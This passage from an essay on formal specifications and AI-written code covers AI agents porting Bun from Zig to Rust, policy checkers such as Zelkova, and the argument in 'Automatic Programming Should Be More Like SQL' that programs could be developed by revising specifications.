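In Bun's case, the designers of Rust had already written the rules. In ordinary Rust, the compiler rejects code that uses memory after freeing it or frees it twice. It also adds the code that frees memory, which Zig programmers have to write themselves. The agents had to write code the compiler would accept, and at one point they had about 16,000 errors to fix.

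Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs. The last Zig version of Bun leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used it to bundle a project's files. After 2,000 repetitions, it was using 6,745 MB, compared with 609 MB for the Rust version. Rust is only part of the reason for the drop, because the team also improved its tools for finding leaks.

About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler does fewer checks. Code is often marked this way because it calls a library written in C or C++. In one case, the agents' code passed memory to a C library and then freed it while the library was still using it. The code compiled, but an AI reviewer found the mistake.

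A program can also follow a memory rule by crashing. The agents had left a temporary number in the code that stores file names, which reduced its capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272. Some real projects reached that limit, and an old mistake then made the program try to write past the end of an array. Rust stopped the program, which is safer than corrupting memory but still leaves the user with a program that doesn't work.

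Rules about access can be just as general. Amazon's Zelkova checks the policies that control who can use a customer's cloud data, and can show whether a policy gives access to the public. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* calls Zelkova an early success for formal methods, but describes the problem it solves as much simpler than general software development.

None of these rules would have caught the fault in Bun's live reloading, which involved no memory error. People can stop reviewing code for the faults that a rule excludes, but they still have to look for other faults.

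### Products that people understand only by using them

Suppose a company wants to make an app that helps families plan their week. The families ask for a shared calendar, but after using one for a month, they realise that their real problem is forgetting whose turn it is to collect the children. Even if the company had written a precise specification of the calendar and an AI had proved the code correct, most of that work would have been wasted.

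A better specification language would not have helped, because the families didn't yet know what they wanted. Longer interviews might not have helped either, since the families could only have described an app they imagined. The company needs to build something rough, watch people use it and change it quickly. AI has made this process much cheaper, and writing a formal specification for each attempt would slow it down.

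Even after the families know what they want, a checker can't tell whether they find a screen confusing. Lahiri also asks what a postcondition would mean for an event handler, the code that responds to clicks and messages. Users come to rely on features nobody meant to promise, a tendency known as Hyrum's law. If an AI regenerates the code from the specification, those features may disappear.

*Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* answers that people can revise specifications just as they revise code. SQL is the usual language for querying databases. A programmer could find Monday's events with this query:

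```sql
SELECT name FROM events WHERE day = 'Monday';
```

The query defines which names belong in the answer but not how to find them. The database works out a search plan and can return the names in any order, because the query doesn't specify one. If users turn out to want the events sorted by time, the programmer adds `ORDER BY start_time` to the query, and the database makes a new plan.

The essay proposes developing whole programs in this way. People would try the program, correct the specification and have a machine generate new code with a new proof. To protect existing data, the new specification could require the program to start with the old version's database. According to the essay, people would get usability, security and privacy wrong at first, as they do now, and improve the specification over time.

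This is a good answer to the claim that changing needs make specifications pointless, since code is still worth writing when needs change. It is less convincing about the effort of writing specifications. According to the essay, specifications are likely to be shortest, relative to the code, in programs whose complexity comes mainly from making them fast. Much of the family app's code would instead determine what appears on the screen and what each button does, and a specification would have to include those details too.

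The essay also suggests a demanding test of whether a specification is complete. A company should imagine that its biggest competitor will write the program and may choose any version that meets the specification. For a sorting function with a time limit, the result might be acceptable. But a competitor could ruin the family app by moving every button with each update, unless the specification forbade it.

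The essay's main reply to Hyrum's law is that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help people avoid them. When the users are other programs, a machine could check a new version against those programs' code. The essay leaves how to do something similar for human users to future research.

The company can still specify the parts of the app that it doesn't expect to change. No family should see another family's data, a deleted event should stay deleted, and "undo" should restore the previous state. A checker can enforce these rules while the designers experiment with everything else.

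| Starting point | Suitable specification | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| An existing program | Its tests, plus comparisons between the old and new programs on fresh inputs | Which old behaviour to keep, what the tests miss, and whether the team can maintain the new code |
| A published standard or file format | A description in a small language from which a tool generates verified code | Whether the description matches the standard, and whether to follow the standard or the programs in use |
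| A short mathematical statement | A contract or theorem, with a proof | The definitions it uses, and matters it leaves out, such as speed or leaked secrets |
| A rule for many programs | A memory-safe language or an automatic policy check | Whether the program does its job, and any code exempt from the rule |
| No earlier statement | Contracts or tests for the stable parts, with more added as people make decisions | Whether people want the product and can use it, which requires letting them try it |
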